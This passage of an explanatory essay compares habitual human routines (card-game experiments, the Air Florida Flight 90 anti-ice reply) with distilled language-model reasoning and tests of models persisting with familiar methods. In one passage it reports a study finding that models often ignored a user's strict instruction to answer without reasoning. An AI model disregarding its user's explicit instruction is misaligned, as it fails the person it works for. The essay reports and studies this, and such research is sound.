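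*Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994) reports an experiment in which pairs of players developed interlocking sequences of moves with the main features of organizational routines. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores their own part in procedural memory, as people do with individual skills. They also warn that such sequences can do harm when people automatically apply them to situations they don't suit.

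Egidi repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, all playing the same 40 deals. There were too many possible sequences to memorize, and Egidi concludes that players learned a few IF-THEN rules from which they could rebuild a sequence when needed. One rule might be to leave a card face up if your partner needs it. Most players explored only a small part of the possible rules. Egidi notes that the experiment could not show whether players were aware of the rules they used, so it doesn't establish that their knowledge was tacit.

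In 1997, Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo used the game much as Luchins used his jars. They trained some pairs on deals that favored one route and other pairs on deals that favored the other, then gave all of them the same deals. The pairs tended to keep the route they had learned, so the difference between the two groups must have come from their training.

But a pair of players, unlike a person solving water-jar problems alone, has a reason to keep its routine. If the Colorkeeper starts looking for the 2 of hearts while the Numberkeeper is also looking for it, they get in each other's way. Neither can safely change routes alone, and they can't agree to change together.

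*Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022) removed this problem by having people play alone. It tested 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy, on up to 32 hands each. One route was best in all of the first 16 hands. The later hands were random, so on average each route was best in half of them. Some players kept using the familiar route when the other was better, whether or not they had mastered the first half. Persistence therefore doesn't require a partner, although the familiar route was also easier to discover, which may explain some of the persistence.

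Among the less expert players, those who stuck to one route were faster and more consistent than those who varied their approach, who often failed to find the best route anyway. Among the experts, those who varied their approach needed fewer moves but took longer, and neither group did better overall. An organization whose staff are still learning may therefore do better with a routine that is sometimes wrong than by leaving everyone to choose.

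### Flight 90

*Habitual routines in task-performing groups* (Gersick and Hackman, 1990) analyzes a case in which a habitual answer may have contributed to 78 deaths. On January 13, 1982, Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737, was about to leave Washington National Airport in a snowstorm. During the checklist that follows engine start, the first officer read out "anti-ice" and the captain answered "off."

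According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), ice blocked the pressure probes in the engine inlets because engine anti-ice, which heats the inlets, was off. As a result, the gauges the pilots used to set thrust showed the intended 2.04 when the true value was about 1.70. The plane took off with too little thrust and with snow on its wings, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. Of the 79 people on board, 74 died, along with four people on the bridge. A simulation indicated that with the correct thrust the plane could have climbed away, even with the snow.

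Investigators disagreed about what the captain had said, but the FBI's audio laboratory concluded that it was "off." The position of the valves in the wreckage also indicated that the system was off.

Gersick and Hackman regard the answer "off" as a group habit, formed by a crew who mostly flew in warm weather. The captain had flown about 1,100 hours since his promotion but had made only eight takeoffs or landings in icing weather. If his flights averaged two hours, that is fewer than one in a hundred of his takeoffs and landings. The first officer had made two in about 1,000 hours. "Off" had therefore nearly always been the right answer. The NTSB noted that the captain seemed to give it without hesitation and that neither pilot discussed the weather at that point.

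The first officer asked the checklist question about anti-ice, which was itself a check on conditions, but the captain's answer apparently no longer depended on whether it was snowing. In Anderson's terms, the captain's rule might have become "IF the first officer says 'anti-ice,' THEN say 'off.'" Adding a check to a procedure gives little protection if practice can turn the check into a reflex.

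The NTSB blamed the crew's limited experience and training in winter flying rather than habit. The two explanations overlap, since a pilot who rarely flies in snow gets little practice at saying "on." It would help to know what the captain answered on the eight earlier occasions.

Another possible explanation is that the captain judged that the manual did not require anti-ice, although nothing on the recording suggests that he considered the rule. The manual then required anti-ice in wet snow and told crews to treat snow as wet above 30°F, but the temperature that day was 24°F. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200* adds that the wording left it unclear how to use the system on the ground. The revised manual requires it on the ground whenever the temperature is 50°F or below and there is visible moisture in any form.

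Habit also explains at most the crew's first answer. They then waited about 20 minutes to take off and talked repeatedly about ice on the wings. The first officer noticed a difference between the two engines' readings and attributed it to hot exhaust from the plane ahead. Anti-ice did not appear on the later checklists, so nothing prompted them to think of it again. They needed to understand what the anti-ice system protected to see what the odd reading might mean.

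When the stall warning sounded near the end of the flight, full thrust would probably have saved the plane, but the crew hesitated. The NTSB suspected a second ingrained rule, since training had taught pilots never to exceed the engines' limits. Those limits protect the engines, which matter less than preventing a crash. As in the tetracycline example, people who know the reason for a rule can tell when to break it.

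### Routines that change

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland gave a more favorable account of routines in 2003, arguing that organizations change their routines by carrying them out. They distinguish people's general idea of a routine, such as "how we hire," from each particular performance of it. No two performances are quite the same, because the applicants, interviewers and deadlines differ. If people like how a variation turned out, they may repeat it, and eventually their general idea of the routine changes too.

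This is a good reason not to treat every routine as a relic. But people can improve a routine this way only if they notice when it turns out badly, and answering "off" had apparently turned out well for years. The same process can also remove a useful step, as when a clerk skips the second signature one busy afternoon, nothing happens, and she learns that she can skip it.

Feldman and Pentland's distinction also helps to describe Flight 90. The written checklist had not changed, and anyone who read it would have thought the crew was checking for ice. But if Gersick and Hackman are right, the way the crew performed the checklist had changed.

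Turnover causes organizations to lose the reasons for their routines, but it can also help them change. In March's 1991 simulation, moderate turnover improved what the organization knew because newcomers had not yet adopted its accepted beliefs. Automation may hinder change. Levitt and March warned in 1988 that computer systems that retrieve routines reliably also remove the accidental experiments that happen when people remember routines imperfectly.

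### Rules against rare dangers

A newcomer who sees no point in a rule may be wrong. The writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton replied that the reformer must first find out why someone put it there.

Organizations have good reason to keep a rule whose purpose they have forgotten if it guards against something rare. When a danger has a 2 percent chance of arising each year, an employee who stays for ten years has only an 18 percent chance of ever seeing it. If the organization drops the rule for five years, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing will happen, and people will say the rule was useless. But five years without trouble is very weak evidence of that. A manager who at first thought the rule equally likely to guard against this danger or against nothing should still put the chance that it matters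 at about 47 percent.

Levitt and March regard such events as especially hard to learn from, because they are rare and the people involved argue about who was responsible. One remedy is to study events that nearly happened. This gives an organization more cases, and people tend to disagree less about them, but the organization has to guess how each would have ended.

If Chesterton's advice were an absolute rule, an organization could never drop a procedure whose origin it could not trace. The effort of keeping the rule matters too, as it does for the manioc cook. An organization should usually keep a precaution against a catastrophe if it takes little effort, even if nobody can explain it. The case for keeping the warehouse's second signature is weaker, because it takes time every day and dropping it might at worst let through a forged order.

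### Ignorance or interest?

Routines can also persist when everyone knows their reason has gone. Suppose an analyst prepares a weekly report for a director who has left. She knows nobody reads it, but she may lose her job if she says so.

Levitt and March observe that making someone responsible for a policy creates an advocate for it. When the policy fails, its advocates tend to conclude that the organization didn't pursue it hard enough. Managers may also have personal reasons to stay in a competency trap. In the example above, a manager who switches methods and moves to another job after six uses leaves a loss of 9 units on her record, and her successor gets the credit for the gains.

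*The Microevolution of Routines*, which describes an experiment with three-person groups, points out that routines help regulate status, relationships and the group's identity as well as getting work done. Members who propose dropping a routine may therefore reopen the question of who is in charge.

Organizations also adopt some routines to look respectable. Levitt and March describe research on American cities that reformed their civil services. How well the reform suited a city helped explain early adoptions, but explained later ones less well. The later cities seem mostly to have imitated other cities. They may never have had the original reason for the reform, but if it made voters trust them, they had another reason for it.

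One way to separate these causes is to tell people that the original reason has gone. If they kept the routine only because they did not know, they should now be willing to drop it. If they still keep it, probably either someone benefits from it or they are following it out of habit. Changing the incentives should help if someone benefits, but much less if the cause is habit.

The pairs in the card game earned more by finishing faster and had no departments to defend, so interests and politics can hardly explain what they did.

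Flight 90 illustrates both kinds of cause. The pilots knew there was snow on the wings. Going back to have it removed would have meant another long delay, which the NTSB thought probably influenced their decision to take off. Turning on the engine anti-ice would have caused no delay and almost no loss of performance. Pressure to leave can therefore explain why they took off with snow on the wings, but not why the captain said "off" for the anti-ice.

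## How is deliberation trained into fast AI responses, and how far is that like practice?

Developers sometimes have a slow process work out answers, then train a language model on those answers without the reasoning. This puts the model in a similar position to a new warehouse clerk who learns to collect two signatures without being told about the forgery that led to the rule.

The idea is older than language models. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points to two game programs. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program evaluated positions by looking several moves ahead, then adjusted its quick scoring formula to give the same result without looking ahead. In 2017, Google's AlphaGo Zero trained its neural network to predict the moves that a long search had recommended in Go, and the better network made the next search stronger.

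### Keeping the answers and discarding the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with a language model that acted as both teacher and pupil. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect questions. The correct answers aren't needed.
2. Have the model answer each question several times by a slow method that writes out intermediate text.
3. Delete the intermediate text. Keep the answer that most attempts agree on, and drop the question if there is no majority.
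4. Train the same model to give that answer directly.

Yu and colleagues compare this to a driver whose route to work becomes "compiled" with repetition. In the last step, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(answer | question)],

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ(answer | question) is the probability that the model gives that answer directly. E is the average over the questions and over the answers drawn from the deliberating process. If the model gives the deliberated answer half the time, the question adds 0.69 to the average. At 99 percent it adds only 0.01. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that reducing this loss is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution of answers closer to that of the process it imitates.

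The formula contains no term for the rationale, so two processes that reason differently but always give the same answers produce identical training data. For example, if the slow process reaches an answer through two errors that cancel out, the training example is the same as if it had reached that answer by sound reasoning.

| Task | Direct answers before training | With intermediate text | Direct answers after training |
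|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30% | 45% | 98% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56% | 77% | 76% |
| Trivia, with a misleading opinion in the question | 52% | 76% | 81% |
| Judging which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32% | 49% | 58% |
| Grade-school math problems | 8% | 53% | 7% |

On four of the five tasks, the trained model roughly matched or beat the slow method. It could beat its teacher partly because the majority vote removed many of the teacher's mistakes. Without the vote, it scored 88 percent on the letters task.

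More than half of the improvement on that task was possible without deliberation, though. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered by the same kind of vote, its score rose from 30 to 70 percent.

The training clearly failed on the math problems. Only 57 percent of the answers used for training were correct, but a model that had learned to reproduce them would still have scored far above the 7 percent this one did. Yu and colleagues suggest that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. The 7,461 training examples may also have been too few.

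### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got further by removing the reasoning gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, their model first learned to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. They then deleted the first token of this working from the training examples (a token is a word, digit or other short piece of text), trained the model further, deleted the next token, and continued until it gave the answer directly. If the working has m tokens and they have removed the first s, the loss for one example is

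−log p_θ(z₍ₛ₊₁₎, …, zₘ, y | x),

where x is the question, y is the answer and the z's are the tokens of working that remain. When s reaches m, no working is left, and the loss is the same as the one Yu and colleagues used.

GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, got none of its nine-digit multiplications right after training on the answers alone. When it was first trained to write out the working, which was then gradually removed, it got 99 percent right and was about 11 times as fast as a version that still wrote the working out. Both training methods ended with the same loss, which scores only the answer, so the difference in accuracy must come from the weights each model had when that final stage began. A model that has already learned to multiply by writing out the working starts that stage with much of the method in its weights.

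Deleting eight tokens in each pass through the data worked better than deleting 16. On eleven-digit multiplication, the model still needed some of its working, but with part of it removed, it was right more than 70 percent of the time and four times as fast.

Gradual removal also helped with grade-school math, though less. A larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 38 percent of the problems after training on answers alone, 51 percent after gradual removal and 68 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Even 38 percent is far better than the 7 percent in Yu and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues had about 50 times as many examples, so the difference supports the suspicion that Yu and colleagues had too few.

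### Methods since 2025

Much recent distillation keeps the teacher's reasoning in the training data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes training models on up to 16,000 tokens of written reasoning before each answer. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares training on a teacher's full reasoning, on its final answers alone, and on a mixture of the two.

Training on answers alone removes the deliberation. A model trained on written reasoning still works through each problem, so a new fact in the question can change its conclusion, and people can read the steps. But the steps may become routine, as the captain's reply to the anti-ice check apparently did.

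In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used words such as "wait," "perhaps" and "check" while solving math problems. It used them 183 times per response on average when it worked unaided, and nine times when it was given the correct solution. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, and another on 800 correct responses written without it. On a hard math competition for high-school students, the first copy's score fell from 55 to 20 percent, while the second copy's fell to 51.

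The confident responses were also much shorter, which could explain part of the drop. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that penalized only the expressions of doubt. Scores fell again, though by less. Since every training response had the right answer, the usual loss did not discourage the model from dropping its checks.

Some developers train fast and slow answers into one model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on both kinds of example, with a flag in the prompt that selects "thinking" or "non-thinking" mode. The two modes overlap, however. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), one Qwen3 model solved 63 percent of a set of competition problems in thinking mode and 24 percent in non-thinking mode, but even in non-thinking mode it wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem, including words such as "wait". *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes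 the fast mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. Anyone testing whether a model has compiled its reasoning into a fast answer therefore has to check that it didn't write the reasoning out.

Other methods replace written steps with hidden ones, which the model represents as lists of numbers that people can't read directly. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that when this training fails, the hidden steps still represent the numbers in a math problem but retain almost no information about the operators, such as plus and minus. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden reasoning can also skip or merge critical steps without warning.

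### Where the comparison with practice holds

Distillation and practice both greatly reduce the work a task takes. Yu and colleagues trained a model that judges replies in four tokens, down from about 2,100.

Both can also drop a check that made no difference during training. Suppose a slow model recommends antibiotics and always considers the patient's age before it suggests tetracycline. If all the patients in the training examples are adults, a fast model that ignores age has exactly the same loss as one that considers it. Now suppose that one patient in 10,000 is a small child, and that the fast model gives the right answer for such a child only 1 percent of the time. This raises the average loss by

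(1/10,000) × ln 100 ≈ 0.0005.

The model could make up for that by becoming slightly surer about adults, giving the right answer 99.05 percent of the time instead of 99. The check may survive, perhaps because the model learned it earlier and nothing in the new training disturbs it. But the loss puts almost no pressure on the model to keep it, just as the machine operator's practice gave her no reason to keep looking for a hand in the machine.

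Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence that compiled answers become less reliable in unusual cases. They trained small models to keep a running total on a clock face, so that on a seven-hour clock 5 plus 4 makes 2. Models that wrote down every subtotal did well even on sequences whose totals were skewed in ways they hadn't seen in training. As the researchers removed the subtotals, the models often stayed accurate on familiar sequences but got worse on the skewed ones. The researchers suspect that a model without subtotals has to combine many numbers at once and learns to do so reliably only for the kinds of sequence it has practiced.

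This loss does not seem inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a simplified model on a different task, deciding whether a hidden set of digits contains an odd number of ones. They proved that after gradual removal the model gives the right answer for every possible input. This is the machine counterpart of Lewis's perfect composites, which speed up a system without changing what it does.

### Where it breaks down

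In ACT, practice adds new rules and leaves the old ones in place. Training a neural network changes weights that the fast and slow routes share, so learning one can damage the other. Tsilivis and colleagues let their models write out all the subtotals again after training. A model trained on a mixture of short and long working recovered much of its accuracy on unusual sequences, but a model trained by gradually removing its working did not.

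Larger models may keep the ability to reason step by step but use it less often. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four reasoning models on chemistry answers that came with short explanations but no separate reasoning section. Two stopped writing any usable reasoning on chemistry questions, although their scores rose to between 50 and 57 percent. One of them, a Qwen3 model, now reasoned on only 60 percent of grade-school math problems, but it got 98 percent of those right. This suggests that it could still reason well, though it may have reasoned mainly on the easier problems.

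Part of the damage occurred because some training examples contained an empty reasoning section, which taught the models to leave theirs empty. When Twist and colleagues excluded that section from the loss, most of the models kept much more of their reasoning.

Asking a model to think does not always restore deliberation. *GRADE* (2026) describes a model that assesses AI tutors. Before specialized training, turning on its thinking mode made little difference. After training, turning it on cut one of the model's scores from 0.72 to 0.22, because the model left the reasoning section empty and wrote math solutions instead of the required labels. More varied training data brought the score back to 0.72.

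People also have some ability to catch themselves. As *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) describes it, deliberate thought can monitor automatic responses and override one that would break a rule or cause harm. A model that answers in a single pass has no such supervisor unless developers build one. The need for one is practical, because a family of open models for very fast decisions appeared in September 2026. *System Switch* (2026), which studies when such a model should stop and think, reports that they fail on questions that need several steps of inference. (A fast model isn't necessarily a distilled one, so these failures need not come from lost reasoning.)

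On the other hand, someone outside the model can decide that a question needs more thought and ask for it, whereas the commuter would have to notice for herself that the level crossing had gone.

Yu and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, but developers often train a smaller model on a stronger one's output. The smaller model may never have had the reasons behind the answers it learns to give. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues argue that this matters in practice. They report that strong reasoning models can compress their own reasoning and still solve hard problems, while weaker models do badly when they have to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's.

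The amount and variety of training differ too. Luchins's participants solved five problems with one formula, whereas a language model has been trained on almost every method people have written down. But the last stage of its training can still be narrow. Kim and colleagues note that one popular chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions of only six main types.

### Four predictions

The human evidence suggests four things that experiments on distilled models should find. Each could turn out to be wrong.

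| Prediction | Human evidence behind it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A model persists more with a method if that method solved every training problem | After forty set problems, far more people failed the extinction problem than after five | Equal persistence after uniform and mixed training of the same length |
| Persistence is worst where the old answer is still passable | Chess experts often chose a familiar move that was good enough and avoided one that was a blunder | Equal or greater persistence where the old answer is plainly wrong |
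| A model's explanation of its answer follows the textbook method | People's reasons often matched what outsiders would have guessed | Explanations that match the model's actual procedure even when it differs from the textbook |
| The slow route remains available | Hurried people fell back on old responses but did well with more time | A distilled model that, when told to reason at length, fails problems it could previously solve that way |

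All four need a control group, as Luchins's experiments did. Researchers should give the same problems to the model as it was before distillation and to the slow process that supplied the answers. If the slow process also misses the better method, compilation didn't cause the failure.

The word "uniform" in the first prediction needs care, because uniform training can hurt or help depending on what is kept uniform. Kim and colleagues varied the number of training questions from one to 512 and found that self-distilled models did worse on unfamiliar problems when trained on fewer questions. But a uniform order helped in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to solve chains of sums such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b" without writing any steps. When the equations always came in the order of the calculation,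 a model learned to work through them internally and was right 99 percent of the time on chains one step longer than any it had seen. When the equations came in random order, it learned to string the numbers together, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which fails on an equation such as b = 3 − a.

A fixed layout can therefore help a model learn a real procedure. The prediction concerns a different kind of uniformity, in which the same method is always right, so the model never has to check whether it applies. In a small example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained on two-step problems wrote two steps even when one was enough.

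The second prediction may not hold for models that answer in a single pass. Unlike the chess players, such a model has no chance to check where its answer leads before giving it, so it may repeat the old answer just as readily when that answer is wrong. The prediction is more likely to hold for models that write out their steps, or that act, observe the result and act again.

The reasoning about explanations is that a model learns to describe methods from texts in which people describe them. Training on answers alone changes how the model gets an answer but gives it no examples of describing the change. If Deng and colleagues' model could converse and you asked how it multiplied two nine-digit numbers, you would expect it to describe long multiplication, whatever its layers had done. That description could happen to be true, so a fair test needs a model whose procedure is known to be unusual,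 such as one whose errors show that it strings numbers together.

The results for the clock-face models and the model that assesses tutors already cast some doubt on the fourth prediction. A weaker version may hold, in which a model can still reason at length if developers keep some long reasoning in the training data. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this approach and warns that training only on direct answers may degrade a combined model's reasoning. To test the weaker version, researchers should measure both how often a model starts to reason when told to and how often it is right when it does. They should compare the second score on the same problems before and after distillation, because a model that reasons only on easy problems would otherwise look better than it is.

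## Do language models persist with familiar methods that no longer fit?

Luchins knew which method was familiar to his participants because he had just made them practice it. Most tests of Einstellung in language models leave out the practice and rely on whatever the models learned in training. An early exception, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models math problems with worked examples in the prompt. The examples made the models more accurate but did not change how many steps they took, so they did not create a mental set in Luchins's sense. The paper still attributes mental sets to the models because they took several steps on problems that people can solve in one. But a model may write extra steps because it makes fewer mistakes that way.

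### Two medical tests that disagree

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 AI systems on 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The first story in each pair fits one disease. For the second, a language model replaced the decisive evidence with evidence for a rival disease and left the rest unchanged. For each system, Chen and colleagues took the pairs whose first story it had diagnosed correctly and counted how often it repeated that diagnosis for the second.

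| Model | First story right | Of those: repeated the old diagnosis | Gave the new one | Gave another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

(The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.) Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models form stronger expectations and so overlook contrary evidence more often. The pattern is not that clear, because Baichuan-M2, a medical model, had the highest rate of repeated diagnoses, 66 percent, but was less accurate on the first stories than GPT-5 or Kimi K2, whose rate was 47 percent.

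A model can also appear persistent on this measure because it cannot tell two diseases apart. The researchers kept only patients for whom the correct disease and its main rival were almost equally probable. A model that cannot distinguish them and always names the first will get the first story right and repeat that answer on the second, although no familiar idea has blocked a better one. The best general models missed nearly half of the first stories, so this kind of ignorance probably explains some of the errors. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96 percent, but no physicians took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

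*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion using 100 multiple-choice questions. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert. The familiar response is to scan the head for bleeding, but this patient has anencephaly, which the question treats as having no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The right answer is to gather more information. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75 percent, and five physicians averaged 66 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians, while models that do not reason before answering did poorly.

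Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models cannot explain the disagreement. In the anencephaly question, one fact rules out the familiar answer by simple logic, and the correct answer is listed among the options. In *MedEinst*, a model has to weigh overlapping symptoms and choose among 49 diseases. Shidara and colleagues also counted correct answers without a matching ordinary case, so they cannot tell whether a model that answered correctly overcame a tendency toward the familiar answer or never had one. Just over half of their questions offered "seek more data" as an option, and a model that generally favors that option could get some of them right without recognizing that the familiar answer didn't fit.

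The comparison with physicians is weak as well. With only five physicians, the human score could plausibly lie anywhere between 55 and 75 percent. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question, and time pressure makes people more rigid. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55 percent of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, but selecting questions on that basis is bound to make physicians look worse. The two studies are compatible if strong models can drop a familiar answer when one fact plainly excludes it, but often don't when they have to weigh the evidence.

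### Habits in the reasoning itself

Reasoning seemed to help with the medical traps, but it can also lead a model back to a familiar solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 math problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of well-known puzzles. One was the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits keeps multiplying. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile," so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated this as meaning temporarily infertile and calculated the usual sequence.

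To rule out misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only attempts whose early reasoning reflected the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B got 74 percent of these attempts right with its thinking mode off and 38 percent with it on, even though its reasoning reflected the condition more often with thinking on (97 percent of all attempts, compared with 86). With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 80 to 66 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed.

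Every model was instructed to reason step by step, even with its thinking mode off, so these figures compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with none. Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems from 33 to 54 percent but lowered its score on the originals from 75 to 31. Some of the persistence with familiar methods may have been reasonable, since a person who finds one odd word in a famous puzzle might also suspect a misprint. Hints, such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors, raised the score on the altered problems to 45 percent at best. Jang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, causes the rigidity, but they did not identify which part of it is responsible.

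A model can evidently identify a relevant change and still not revise its answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models withdraw a default conclusion when a new fact weakens it, as when you conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. Nearly all the models showed a significant bias toward their earlier conclusion. Sometimes a model correctly labeled the new fact as weakening the conclusion but still gave that conclusion as its answer. The captain of Flight 90 may have made a similar mistake if he knew that it was snowing and still answered "off."

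Written reasoning may help more when the familiar response is a quick association, such as blood thinners and bleeding, than when it is a long derivation. A few written steps can show that the association doesn't apply, but a model given more space to write may use it to reproduce the familiar derivation. This is only a conjecture, and Jang and colleagues tested older models than Shidara and colleagues did. The results in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), on predicting the effects of policies, fall between theirs. Writing out the reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but only by about 5 when the true effect was counterintuitive.

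Models also keep writing out reasoning when users want only an answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, with its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed some explicit reasoning in 99.9 percent of its responses to open-ended questions. The prompt in this condition did not ask the model to leave the reasoning out, so the figure does not show disobedience. When a strict instruction to give only the answer was added, five models complied about 40 percent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. So the models were often ignoring an instruction, but the method they kept using still worked. They answered directly more readily when the question included answer choices.

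### Memory, wording or training?

None of these studies controlled what the models were trained on, so they can't show why a model persists with a familiar method. It may persist because developers distilled it, because the familiar version of the problem appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data (general text used in the first and largest stage of training), or because the question is worded like a familiar one.

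Memory of the familiar version clearly matters in some cases. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models, all answering without extended reasoning, got 85 percent of the originals right but 51 percent of the altered versions. People did the opposite, getting 51 percent of the originals right and 81 percent of the altered versions.

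The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. Models that reproduced the rest almost exactly for more riddles also solved more of the originals. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

The human comparison provides little evidence about Einstellung, because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no familiar solution to persist with. The wording probably misled the models too, since both versions end with the question of how this is possible, which suggests a trick.

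These models were among the newest in any of the tests, and their results varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had one of the largest drops in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, about as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an equally conspicuous drop. Progress in one model family therefore doesn't mean the problem is disappearing everywhere, and the exact rates go out of date within months.

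*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* measured familiarity by citations instead and got a different result. Models were no more accurate on findings that researchers had cited more often. They were only 39 percent accurate on one of the most cited, that fining parents for collecting children late from daycare led more parents to come late. But citations measure how well known the correct answer is, not how often a model has read the idea it would have to overcome, in this case that fines discourage people.

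A model that keeps giving one answer may have lost the ability to produce others, or may just produce that one more readily. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested these two explanations using logic puzzles with several correct solutions. Each of six models with downloadable weights tended to repeat the same solution. On puzzles with six solutions, three of the models gave their least frequent one in only 4 to 10 percent of attempts. When added clues ruled out every other solution, those three models found it at least 95 percent of the time. The alternatives were still available, much as old rules remain in ACT after practice.

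The models often favored the solution that a search in a fixed order would reach first. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which a puzzle listed its options, the share of answers giving the solution that such a search would now reach first rose by 30 to 52 percentage points. If a test always lists the options in the same order, researchers could easily mistake this preference for a deep habit.

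One of their experiments comes close to Luchins's distinction between critical and extinction problems. When an earlier answer stayed in the conversation, the model OLMo was 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to give it again. When clues ruled that answer out, the earlier answer made almost no difference to whether OLMo found the correct one. This supports the prediction that models, like chess experts, persist most where the old answer is still acceptable. However, the clues also made the puzzles easier, and OLMo could write out its reasoning.

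### Before and after the steps are removed

Tsilivis and colleagues have made the closest comparison so far of models before and after they lose their written steps. Their clock-face models became less accurate on skewed sequences as training removed the subtotals. Even models with a single layer could learn to give the final total directly. A single layer cannot do a long series of additions one after another, so these models had apparently replaced the old procedure with another that gave the same totals on familiar sequences, rather than learning to run the old one faster. In ACT, by contrast, a merged rule still performs the original actions in order. The skewed sequences did not call for a new method, however, so the models' lower accuracy does not show that they persist with a familiar method when a better one is available.

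A model can also rely on a shortcut even if it was never trained on written steps. Lin and colleagues trained models on shuffled equations using only questions and answers. On five-step problems, the models were about 90 percent accurate when combining the numbers directly gave the right answer, but 20 percent or less when one equation subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. GPT-4o had a similar weakness when it answered without writing out steps. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two equations had this form.

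Unlike the machine operator, who never saw a hand in the machine, these models were trained on many exceptions. A quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so about 68 percent of the five-step training problems (1 − 0.75⁴) contained at least one such step. The models still used the shortcut, probably because the full calculation was too hard to learn from answers alone.

Removing written steps can also make a model more robust. For *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) built pairs of similar cause-and-effect questions that had opposite answers. They trained models on one question of each pair and tested them on the other, so a model that went by resemblance would give the wrong answer. Models trained with reasoning steps did better than models trained only on answers, even when the researchers gradually removed the steps during training. When irrelevant text was put in front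 of the reasoning, models that still wrote their steps lost more accuracy than those that had internalized them. This may only be because a model that doesn't write steps has less for the text to disrupt, but the results are still evidence against assuming that internalized reasoning is always more superficial.

The evidence is thinner for students that learn to write out a teacher's reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely the amount such students reasoned on different problems matched the teacher's pattern, before and after distillation. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.32, though imitation should have raised it, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to trace a student's reasoning in a new situation to either its teacher or its own earlier patterns, which could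 help show where a persistent habit came from.

### A water-jar experiment for models

An experiment closer to Luchins's could distinguish between these causes. Researchers would need to control the model's training and use new numbers in the jar problems, because the original problems are probably in models' training data.

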